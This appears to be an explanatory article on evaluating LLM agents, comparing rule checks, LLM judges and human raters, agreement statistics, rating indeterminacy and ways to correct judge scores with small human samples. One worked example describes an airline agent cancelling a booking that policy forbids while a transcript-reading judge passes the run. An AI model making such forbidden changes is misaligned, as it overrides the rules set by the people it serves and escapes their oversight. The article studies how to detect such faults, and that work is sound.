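# Evaluating LLM agents without a single correct answer: combining automated metrics with human validation

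## What is scored in an agent evaluation, and by whom

An agent is a system in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, usually by calling tools. It might query a database, read the results and decide what to do next. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. When a task has one correct answer, a program can score the agent's answer by comparing it with a key. Much of the work people now give agents has no key, or has one for only part of the task.

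A physician might ask an agent whether an existing drug could help against Huntington's disease. The agent turns the question into a query on a biomedical database, retrieves the genes linked to the disease, passes them to an algorithm that finds closely connected genes, tests whether the resulting group shares a biological function, and explains the result in ordinary language. *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex* (Süwer, Bagemihl et al., 2025) describes an agent of this kind. An evaluator can check against a key whether the agent chose the right tool and whether the query returned the right records. But two competent experts can reasonably disagree about whether the final explanation interprets the statistics soundly and whether it leaves out something the physician needed (a condition known as rating indeterminacy).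 Süwer and colleagues conclude that such a system needs both automated metrics and manual validation.

### Runs, transcripts and outcomes

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from request to end. Papers also call it a trial, episode or trajectory. An agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times. The transcript of a run records its messages, tool calls and tool results.

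An agent's transcript may not match the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. An evaluator can therefore score the outcome or the process that led to it, including which tools the agent chose and which rules it followed. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides evaluation goals in roughly this way, with task completion and output quality on one side and tool use and planning on the other.

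Anthropic advises teams to grade, in most cases, what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not foresee, and a check for one fixed sequence of tool calls would fail them. But outcomes alone can mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads transcripts alongside its pass rates partly because a bug in the test environment can stop an agent that would otherwise have succeeded, and the pass rate does not distinguish this from a failure by the agent. An agent can also reach the right result by breaking a rule, which graders can detect only by examining the process.

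### Rule checks, judges and human raters

A rule check is a score computed by fixed code, without calling a model. It reads structured data, such as the final state of a database or the result of a test suite, and returns a pass, a fail or a number. The same input always gives the same score, but the rule can be too rigid. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents reproduce published research, Anthropic found a check that rejected the answer "96.12" because the key held "96.124991…".

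A judge is a language model that an evaluator has prompted to score another system's output or transcript. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) writes it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to score, C is whatever else the evaluator supplies and ŷ is the verdict. The verdict can be a grade, a preference or a written critique, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) notes that a judge can also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement. An ordinary judge has access only to x and C. If the transcript reports that the agent saved a file, the judge cannot check the folder, and it cannot look up database records or live web pages unless someone includes them in x or C. Newer judges that are themselves agents can fetch such evidence before they decide, and they are the main subject of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*.

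C often contains a rubric, a set of written criteria that a person or a judge uses to score an output. A checklist is a rubric whose items are each marked as met or not met. *VADE* (2026), a system for building financial research tasks, writes a detailed rubric for each task, listing the facts and figures a good answer must contain, the allowed error for each number, and the alternative answers to accept.

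In human validation, people score a sample of outputs to test, correct or replace the automated scores. These raters may know things that neither code nor a judge does, but they too depend on what the evaluator shows them. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in business software, pairs of raters scored the agents' replies to users after seeing only what the judge had seen, without the tool calls or the database. The judge matched the raters on 92 of the 96 replies on which both raters agreed, a figure that excludes another 12 replies on which they split. This is good evidence about the judge's reading of replies, but no evidence about whether the agent updated the right record.

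One run described in detail in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how much a score depends on what the scorer reads. A simulated customer asks an airline agent to cancel a booking, and the agent cancels it even though the airline's policy forbids this. A rule check that compares the final database with the correct one fails the run, but a judge that reads the transcript, which is polite and ends smoothly, passes it. A second, much simpler rule check tests only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. It also fails the run, and it identifies the fault as a write that should not have happened.

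Scorers also differ in whether they grade one output by itself, for example 4 out of 5, or choose the better of two outputs, which is called a pairwise preference. Comparison suits small differences that are hard to put a number on, but it doesn't show whether either output is good enough to use. Scores and preferences also can't be safely converted into each other. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give output A a 5 and output B a 4 but not prefer A when it sees the two together, and that it may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

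### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Measurement theory distinguishes between a score's reliability and its construct validity. Reliability is how consistent the score is across raters, occasions or calls to a judge. Construct validity is how well it measures the quality it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but lacks construct validity.

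*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first of two answers. Its test-retest reliability is perfect because it repeats every verdict when asked again, but its verdicts do not depend on what the answers say. Real judges show milder versions of this problem. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for both test-retest reliability and position bias, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but the share of its verdicts favoring the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

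The gap can be just as wide on agent runs. Im had a judge score 2,160 runs twice each. The two verdicts matched on 98.2% of the runs, but the judge's verdict matched the database comparison on only 56.2%. Human annotators later confirmed 11 forbidden database changes in a sample of 120 runs. The judge had passed all 11, and repeating its calls would not have exposed the problem.

Testing validity requires a good outside standard, which in practice usually means human scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small judge models score 300 answers. The judges gave the same score three times in a row on 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human average (a correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, 0 is none). The nine people agreed almost perfectly with one another, so their scores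 are unlikely to be the cause of the low correlations. The models are old and small, so we can infer little about current ones from this result, but the distinction between consistency and validity holds regardless.

People do not always supply a single standard, either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each panel's pooled label (one label made from several people's ratings) was reliable. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete without specifying which humans.

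### Measuring agreement

Most of the evidence on judges can be summarized in a two-by-two table. The table below uses counts from *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents in regulated industries, where an expert and a judge each passed or failed 120 runs. The counts illustrate the arithmetic, but they are weak evidence of how the judge would do on new runs because *CXBench* used these same runs to refine it.

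| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 83 | 87 |
| Total | 27 | 93 | 120 |

The 10 runs that the judge passed and the expert failed are false passes. The 4 that the judge failed and the expert passed are false fails. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 23 of 27, or 85%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 83 of 93, or 89%. Both measures treat the expert's verdict as correct. The denominator of a reported error rate is worth checking, because the same 10 false passes are 8% of all runs, 11% of the bad runs and 30% of the runs that the judge passed. The last figure matters most to a team that ships every output the judge passes.

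Raw agreement is the share of runs on which the two verdicts match, (23 + 83) / 120, or 88.3%. Some of that would arise by luck. The judge passed 27.5% of the runs and the expert 22.5%. If each had handed out verdicts at those rates without looking, both would have passed 0.275 × 0.225 = 0.062 of the runs and both would have failed 0.725 × 0.775 = 0.562, which makes a chance agreement of 0.624. Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two scorers actually fill:

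κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.883 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624) = 0.69

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what luck would give, and negative values are worse than luck.

When nearly every item passes, a handful of disagreements lowers kappa sharply, because chance agreement is already high and leaves little room for agreement above it. The next table compares the *CXBench* counts with two invented cases. The first keeps the 10 false passes and 4 false fails but assumes that the expert passed 107 of the 120 runs. The second applies the judge's sensitivity and specificity (to within rounding) to 1,000 runs, of which 950 are good.

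| Case | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CXBench* counts | 88.3% | 62.4% | 0.69 | 85% | 89% |
| Same errors, most runs good | 88.3% | 84.6% | 0.24 | 96% | 23% |
| Same judge, most runs good | 85.4% | 78.3% | 0.33 | 85% | 90% |

Kappa falls steeply in both invented cases, for different reasons. With the same errors and mostly good runs, the judge catches only 3 of 13 bad runs, so the low kappa is a fair warning. In the last row, the judge is as good as before and only the mix of runs has changed. Readers can tell the two cases apart by looking at specificity, but not from kappa alone.

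Published figures show the same effect. The two annotators in the study by Im labelled the runs again after agreeing on what counts as compliance with the airline's or shop's policy. Their raw agreement rose from 0.650 to 0.742, but κ stayed at 0.306 because both now marked more runs as compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a κ of −0.11 on a rating scale where the scores were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. If both scorers give every item the same label, the formula for κ divides zero by zero, which is presumably why *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by agents, leaves κ blank for some questions with 100% agreement.

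Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. Norman and colleagues want κ or a similar statistic as the main figure, since raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ because its labels are lopsided by design, and reports raw agreement along with alternatives that lopsided labels distort less. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that κ is the wrong measure for choosing a judge when the true labels are known. They prefer the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is about 87% for the *CXBench* counts, 60% for the second row and 88% for the third. That seems right when the true labels are known, but in open-ended work the human labels are themselves in doubt. Kappa remains useful for comparing two human raters when neither can be assumed correct, while sensitivity and specificity are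 more informative once a team has labels it is willing to treat as correct. Readers can calculate all of these measures if a paper reports the four counts.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to graded scales, where a 4 against a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Again, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that lopsided labels can lower α too. A high α among judges shows only that they agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges scoring the comprehensiveness of legal analyses reached an α of 0.41, while three people reached 0.09, yet each judge's scores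 correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. Because the people agreed so little, their average is an unreliable reference, and the low correlations don't show whether the judges or the people were wrong.

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how closely two scorers agree on the order of a set of items. It is the number of pairs they rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with adjustments for ties. It suits a team that only needs to know which of several agents is best. A judge that gives every agent ten points too many can still have a τ of 1 with human raters, but it would be unreliable for deciding whether an agent meets a fixed passing score.

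## Theory: why accuracy fails when several answers are reasonable

Accuracy is the share of items on which an answer matches the correct one. It assumes that each item has exactly one correct label and that the scorer knows it. When no answer key exists, evaluators usually make one by asking several people to label each item and keeping the most common label. Researchers often call this the gold label and validate a judge by counting how often its verdicts match the gold labels.

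Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts scoring answers against a single correct label for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but not for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, give two reasons why this method fails. Some questions have more than one correct answer, so a single correct label does not exist. Other questions have one correct answer, but raters disagree so much that the scorer cannot tell which it is.

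### Where the single label breaks down

In the most familiar case, accuracy fails because a task has several valid outputs. A good translation, summary or piece of advice can take many forms, and researchers who score generated text stopped relying on a single answer key long ago. Basile and colleagues note that BLEU and ROUGE, two standard automatic scores for translations and summaries, can compare an output with several reference texts. Extra references reduce the problem, but nobody can write down every acceptable answer to an open-ended request.

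Agents can also reach the same output by several valid routes. If a task takes six steps and the agent has two sound choices at each, there are 64 valid routes, and grading against an answer key that lists only one of them marks the other 63 as errors. Following Anthropic's advice to grade what the agent produced instead of its route avoids this problem. A team that cares about the route can check a constraint that every valid route must satisfy, such as asking the customer before charging a card, but this measures compliance rather than accuracy.

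Unclear criteria cause trouble even when there is only one output to score. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes between ambiguity, where the instruction leaves out context that a rater needs, and vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. Suppose raters must say whether a medical answer is helpful. The task is ambiguous if they don't know whether a physician or a patient asked the question, and "helpful" is still vague once they know. Detailed rubrics can contain vague terms too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which tells a judge to flag faults such as asymmetric coverage. People with different politics will disagree about what counts as symmetric, so any score will fit some of their views better than others.

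Raters who share the context and the definition may still disagree on principle. Basile and colleagues describe an index, from earlier work on hate speech, that compares agreement within groups of raters to agreement between groups. When the members of each of two groups agree with one another but the groups give opposite labels, a majority vote returns the view of the larger group. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people of different backgrounds see political images, warns that a single number then favors whichever group dominates the pool of raters.

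Finally, one number can merge several qualities. Suppose two experts agree that report A scores 5 for sound statistics and 2 for completeness, and that report B scores 2 and 5. The first expert gives soundness 70% of the weight, so A gets 4.1 overall and B gets 2.9. The second gives completeness 70%, so A gets 2.9 and B gets 4.1. An evaluator who collects only the overall grades could not tell that the experts differ only in how they weight the two qualities.

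### Forced choices and response sets

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how such problems distort the choice of a judge. It studies rating indeterminacy, which can arise even with a single rater, when that person finds more than one rating of an item reasonable. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about individual experts who assess software.

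Rating instructions usually hide indeterminacy by requiring a forced choice, in which the rater picks only one option. Raters can instead give a response set by marking every option that is reasonable. A Yes/No question has two options but three possible response sets: only Yes, only No, or both. Guerdan and colleagues call a task underspecified when it has more possible response sets than options. Adding a Maybe option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable, makes this task fully specified because each response set then has its own option.

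Their model splits the answers that an evaluator observes into three parts:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters who would accept each response set after careful thought, which reflects real differences in interpretation. E is rater error, the chance that someone who would accept one set on reflection reports a different one, perhaps through inattention. F gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option when forced to choose only one. O is the resulting share of raters who choose each option.

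Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic, and none makes an error. Forty accept only Yes, 20 accept only No, and 40 find both reasonable. When forced to choose, 36 of those last 40 answer No, perhaps because they hesitate to condemn a comment when in doubt. Yes then gets 40 + 4 = 44 votes, and No gets 20 + 36 = 56. The majority label is No, although 80 people find Yes reasonable and only 60 find No reasonable.

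Suppose a team wants to choose between two judges and samples 100 ratings of this comment from each. Judge A has the same response sets as the people but leans toward Yes when forced to choose. Judge B never finds both answers reasonable.

| Out of 100 ratings | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Accept only No | 20 | 20 | 56 |
| Accept both | 40 | 40 | 0 |
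| Answer Yes when forced | 44 | 76 | 44 |
| Answer No when forced | 56 | 24 | 56 |
| Find Yes reasonable | 80 | 80 | 44 |
| Find No reasonable | 60 | 60 | 56 |

On the forced choices, judge B matches the people exactly, with the same 44–56 split and the same majority answer, No. Judge A's majority answer is Yes, so it is scored as wrong against the gold label. But suppose the team wants to hide any comment that at least half of the people could reasonably call toxic. According to the people's response sets, this comment should be hidden. Judge A hides it, but judge B, which the usual validation would pick, lets it through.

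More raters would not fix this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, an evaluator can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified. In the example, the two forced-choice shares must add up to 100%, so they contain only one independent number, while the three response-set shares contain two. A population split 40–20–40 and one split 44–56–0 can therefore produce identical data.

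How much this matters depends on what the judge is for. Guerdan and colleagues consider two uses. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to allow and is scored on how often its decisions match those human raters would make. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates a rate, such as the share of outputs that are toxic, and is scored on how close its estimate is to the human raters'. A judge with ten false passes and ten false fails estimates the rate perfectly but makes 20 wrong filtering decisions, so the best judge for one use may not be the best for the other. Statistical methods that correct a judge's estimate with a small human sample have the same problem if the human labels come from forced choices.

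### What choosing the wrong judge costs

The first version of Guerdan and colleagues' research tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, using a public dataset of online comments. The judge that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounts for indeterminacy. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extended the experiment to 11 rating tasks and nine models, and the largest drop in performance was 31%.

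The tasks came from existing datasets and covered qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues gave the judges both kinds of instruction and sampled ten answers per item. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume how people's response sets relate to those choices. They described this relation with β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option also considered the positive one reasonable. In the toxicity example, 36 of the 56 people who chose No also accepted Yes, so β is 0.64. The researchers estimated β for each judge, then tried values within the range of those estimates for people.

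On the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges, so identical forced choices from two judges could reflect quite different judgments. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened even with β set to zero for people, because the judges' forced choices still did not show their response sets.

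Ordinary agreement measures are sometimes adequate. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that all the agreement measures they compared did about equally well when the task was fully specified, and also when people and judges leaned the same way on items where both answers were reasonable. Measures based on a single majority label chose poorly when people and judges leaned in opposite directions, as the people and judge A do in the example. A team can check for opposite leanings by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the main experiment, 100 such pairs of ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

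The mechanism follows from the mathematics, but the size of the loss is less certain. Nobody measured β for people, and the language models tested are several generations old. The items were also short texts, whereas raters have much more to weigh in an agent's transcript. The mathematical model also assumes that everyone who accepts the same response set makes the forced choice with the same probabilities, but a cautious physician and a confident one might both accept two diagnoses and tend to choose different ones when asked for one.

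### Disagreement as data

Language researchers debate what evaluators should do when raters differ. Plank calls differences between labels that are all plausible "human label variation". She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and she distinguishes this variation from errors such as slips of attention. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) use "perspectivist" for approaches that treat disagreement as a source of information.

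The first reason to keep the variation is that it is common. Plank cites a study of inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. Basile and colleagues point to similar findings in tasks that seem objective, such as labeling a word as a noun or a verb. They attribute the differences to the people, the items and the circumstances, since the same person may answer differently on another day. If much of this variation is legitimate, accuracy against a gold label penalizes systems for reasonable answers and does not show which errors were serious.

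Some researchers would instead clean the data until raters agree, or score systems only on items where they already do. Basile and colleagues object that this discards information and hides the true nature of the task. The objection is especially strong for agents, because dropping the contested items would leave mostly lookups and bookings, which rule checks handle well, and remove the advice and interpretation tasks that teams need judges to evaluate.

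The evidence that keeping variation improves evaluation is weaker. Basile and colleagues cite a 2021 competition with five datasets, in which models that accounted for noise and disagreement nearly always had the best cross-entropy scores. But cross-entropy rewards a model for reproducing the spread of human labels, so models that learned from the spread had an advantage by design. The result shows that models can learn the spread, but not whether the resulting scores lead to better decisions.

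### Carelessness, standards and cut-offs

Some disagreement comes from error, but error does not seem to explain most of it in at least some data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts inattention, unclear guidelines and administrators' mistakes as noise, which a team should find and fix.

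It is hard to tell whether disagreement on a particular item reflects several reasonable answers or rater error, and Plank calls this an open challenge. One test is to ask the same raters again and check whether their answers are consistent. This can mislead if raters must pick a single answer, because a careful rater who finds both Yes and No reasonable may choose differently each time. Asking both times for response sets, meaning every answer the rater finds reasonable, would separate this rater from an inattentive one. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) declines to classify variation as signal or noise in advance, which seems sensible for a team that has not yet run such a test.

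In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, rater error had little effect on the ranking of judges as long as the agreement measure was not based on a single majority label. It distorted estimates of a rate much more, particularly when the errors tended to go in one direction.

Another reply is that professions have standards even for questions with several reasonable answers. Two physicians may recommend different drugs, each within accepted practice, and both reject a third that interacts dangerously with what the patient already takes. An answer is therefore not acceptable just because some raters accept it, since they may lack the relevant knowledge. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* acknowledges that an evaluator who treats a factual question as a matter of perspective may end up modeling noise. Evaluators have to choose raters before deciding how to combine their ratings. Guerdan and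 colleagues leave the choice of raters to the evaluator, who might want the views of all users in a region or only those of licensed radiologists.

This reply weakens the claim that every label deserves equal weight, but it does not justify using a single gold label. A professional standard separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and a response set records the same distinction. If seven physicians prefer the first drug and three prefer the second, a majority label marks the second as an error, even though all ten might consider it acceptable.

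The most practical reply is that a filter must still allow or block each output, and a team must still release an agent or hold it back. Guerdan and colleagues accept this and treat the cut-off as an explicit policy choice, but the choice is still hard. In the toxicity example, 80 people find "toxic" reasonable and 60 find "not toxic" reasonable, so both labels clear a cut-off of 50%. The comment would be blocked under a rule that blocks whatever half the raters could call toxic, but allowed under a rule that allows whatever half could call harmless. The team has to decide whether wrongly blocking a comment is worse than wrongly allowing one. A majority vote avoids this decision, but the result then depends on which label raters tend to pick when they find both reasonable and must choose one.

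A pooled label can be a legitimate way to reach a decision even when it doesn't describe the truth accurately. Using the same label as proof that a judge is accurate is a problem, because pooling can hide disagreement among people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that it can make judges appear to match or surpass people on items where people disagree.

### What each remedy gives up

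Response sets address the problem of forced choices most directly. Guerdan and colleagues compare the share of people who find each option reasonable with the share of the judge's answers that include it, then sum the squared differences. In the toxicity example, the result is 0 for judge A and 0.13 for judge B, which correctly ranks judge A as better. A simpler score counts a judge as correct whenever its single answer falls within the people's response set, but it distinguishes judges much less well, because nearly any answer counts as correct when most sets contain both options.

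Response sets can also take more effort to collect when there are many options, because a rater has to consider each one separately. For a Yes/No question, marking both answers may be easier than struggling to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues warn that one to three ratings per item are too few to capture indeterminacy, whichever measure a team uses. Their method also requires a fixed list of options, so it does not directly cover scores on a continuous scale from 1 to 100.

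A Maybe option requires fewer ratings. In the simulations, judges selected with one rating per item on a fully specified task did as well as those selected with three ratings per item on an underspecified one. But a Maybe rating doesn't show why the rater chose it. A rater who lacks context and a rater who sees good arguments on both sides would both choose Maybe, although only the lack of context is easy to fix.

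Rating distributions keep the share of people who chose each option instead of only the winner. They work with data that teams already have, provided that someone kept the individual ratings. The usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum runs over the options, where p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the share of the judge's answers that gave it. The sum is zero when the two distributions match and grows large when the judge almost never gives an answer that many people gave. Among the measures that need only forced choices, this one often selected the best judges in the experiment. It stayed close to the response-set measure until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Swapping p and q made the selections worse.

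However, a distribution cannot undo the effect of the forced choice. In the toxicity example, the KL divergence is 0 for judge B and 0.23 for judge A, which ranks them in the wrong order. A distribution also doesn't show who holds which view. A 50–50 split among nurses and doctors might mean that each profession divides evenly or that all the nurses disagree with all the doctors. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) similarly criticized a later round of the competition on learning from disagreement for measuring the overall level of disagreement but not individual perspectives. Its model predicted each rater's labels separately and did not beat a simpler baseline on the official measure. A team could score judges against individual raters in the same way, but it would need many ratings from each person and would still have to decide whose view prevails.

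Scoring qualities on separate axes helps when one number would merge them. In the earlier example, separate scores would show that the two experts agree about both reports. But separate scores don't automatically rank the agents, so to choose one, the team must set the weights that the experts disagreed about. A score on a single axis can also be unclear. Guerdan and colleagues found β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on fluency alone.

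Checklists go further and break a quality into specific items. "Names the drug interactions listed in the patient's record" is much less open to interpretation than "is complete", and the same item can apply to many different answers. But an item is often clearer only because the checklist's writer chose one interpretation, so high agreement may mean that everyone is consistently applying that writer's view. A checklist also misses valid approaches that its writer did not foresee and serious faults that no item covers. Guerdan and colleagues think that more specific rubrics reduce indeterminacy but cannot easily remove it from every item.

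A team might combine these remedies by writing checklist items for facts and prohibited actions, scoring the remaining qualities on separate axes, and collecting response sets where raters still find several scores reasonable. This seems better than applying one remedy everywhere because the failures have different causes, but none of the experiments described here tested such a combination.

### Questions that need data

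The theory explains how a judge can agree with people on every gold label and still make the wrong decisions, but not how often this happens in agent evaluations. The frequency depends on how many tasks are indeterminate and on how people and judges lean when forced to choose. The proof by Guerdan and colleagues implies that it cannot be determined from existing forced-choice datasets when tasks are underspecified. Estimating it requires asking raters for response sets, preferably experts in the work the agent is meant to do.

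The model also defines the target as the raters' considered opinion, so it cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If 100 careful people read only the transcript of the airline run that Im described, without the policy or the database, all of them might miss the forbidden cancellation and accept "pass" as the only reasonable rating. A judge that matched their response sets exactly would also pass the run.

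## Statistical theory: correcting many judge scores with few human labels

A team often has far more agent runs than people can score, but wants to know the pass rate θ, the share of runs that people would pass if they scored them all. A judge scores n of the runs. People and the judge both score a smaller random sample of m other runs, called the calibration set. The human labels give an estimate of θ that is right on average but imprecise, because m is small. The judge's scores can be used to estimate precisely the share of runs that the judge passes, but this share may differ from θ.

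Suppose the true pass rate is 50%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The judge scores 1,000 runs, and people label another 100, of which 50 are good and 50 are bad. The judge passes 95% of the good runs and 40% of the bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%.

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how much it typically varies around its own average across repeated samples. For the judge's raw score, it is 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so here it runs from about 65% to 70%, which is far from the true rate. Scoring more runs would narrow the interval but would not remove the judge's bias.

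The size of the error also depends on the agent's true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. The judge in the example overstates true rates below 89% and understates those above it. This judge also understates differences between agents. If the true pass rate rises by 10 points, the reported rate rises by only 5.5.

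### Three ways to correct the score

The oldest correction comes from medicine. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If p is the share of runs that the judge passes, then

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers good runs that the judge passes, and the second covers its false passes. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

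θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.675 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.275 / 0.55 = 50%. The denominator is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates good runs from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average score and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

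θ = judge's pass rate on the n runs − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on the m runs)

Among the 100 labeled runs, we would expect 20 false passes and 2.5 false fails, which would make the judge's pass rate on those runs 17.5 points too high. Subtracting 17.5 points from 67.5% gives a corrected pass rate of 50%.

PPI++ is a refinement that gives the judge a weight, λ:

θ = human pass rate on the m runs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the n runs − judge's pass rate on the m runs)

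The difference in brackets is a check on the luck of the draw. If the judge passes more of the labeled runs than of the others, the labeled sample was probably a little too easy, and the human pass rate should come down. How far it comes down depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. With λ = 0 the formula ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

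λ = n / (n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p))

which is 0.57 in the example. In practice, a team estimates it from the calibration set.

All three corrections give 50% on average (Rogan–Gladen only approximately, when the error rates are themselves estimates), but they differ in precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each, which is the square of its standard error. For the example, their formulas give these results:

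| Method | Standard error | Human labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.4 points | 46 |
| Human labels alone | 5.0 points | 100 |
| PPI | 4.7 points | 116 |
| PPI++ | 4.1 points | 146 |

With PPI++, the judge's 1,000 verdicts add the worth of about 46 human labels. With Rogan–Gladen, the team would have been better off ignoring the judge. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is

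(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/50 + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/50) / J²

The three terms in the numerator are 0.00022, 0.00120 and 0.00024, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 50 bad runs. Dividing by J² more than triples the total.

The methods are vulnerable to different kinds of bad luck. In one case, the judge fails 34 of the 50 bad calibration runs instead of the expected 30. In another, its error rates are exactly as expected, but the random sample contains 56 good runs instead of 50. The two accidents are about equally likely.

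| Estimate of θ | Judge fails 34 of the 50 bad runs | Sample contains 56 good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Human labels alone | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| PPI | 54.0% | 52.7% |
| PPI++ | 52.3% | 54.1% |

Rogan–Gladen uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the share of randomly chosen runs that were labeled good, about half here, even though that share is itself an estimate of θ. Using the human labels alone leaves out the judge's scores, so PPI++ combines both sources and weights them.

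Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method improves on a well-tuned PPI++ when the scores are pass or fail. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

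They found the same order on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes for each pair of models, or 41 to 49 labels, to correct two judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate, which ranges from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which gives almost no information. Without correction, the judges' intervals missed the true win rate every time in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

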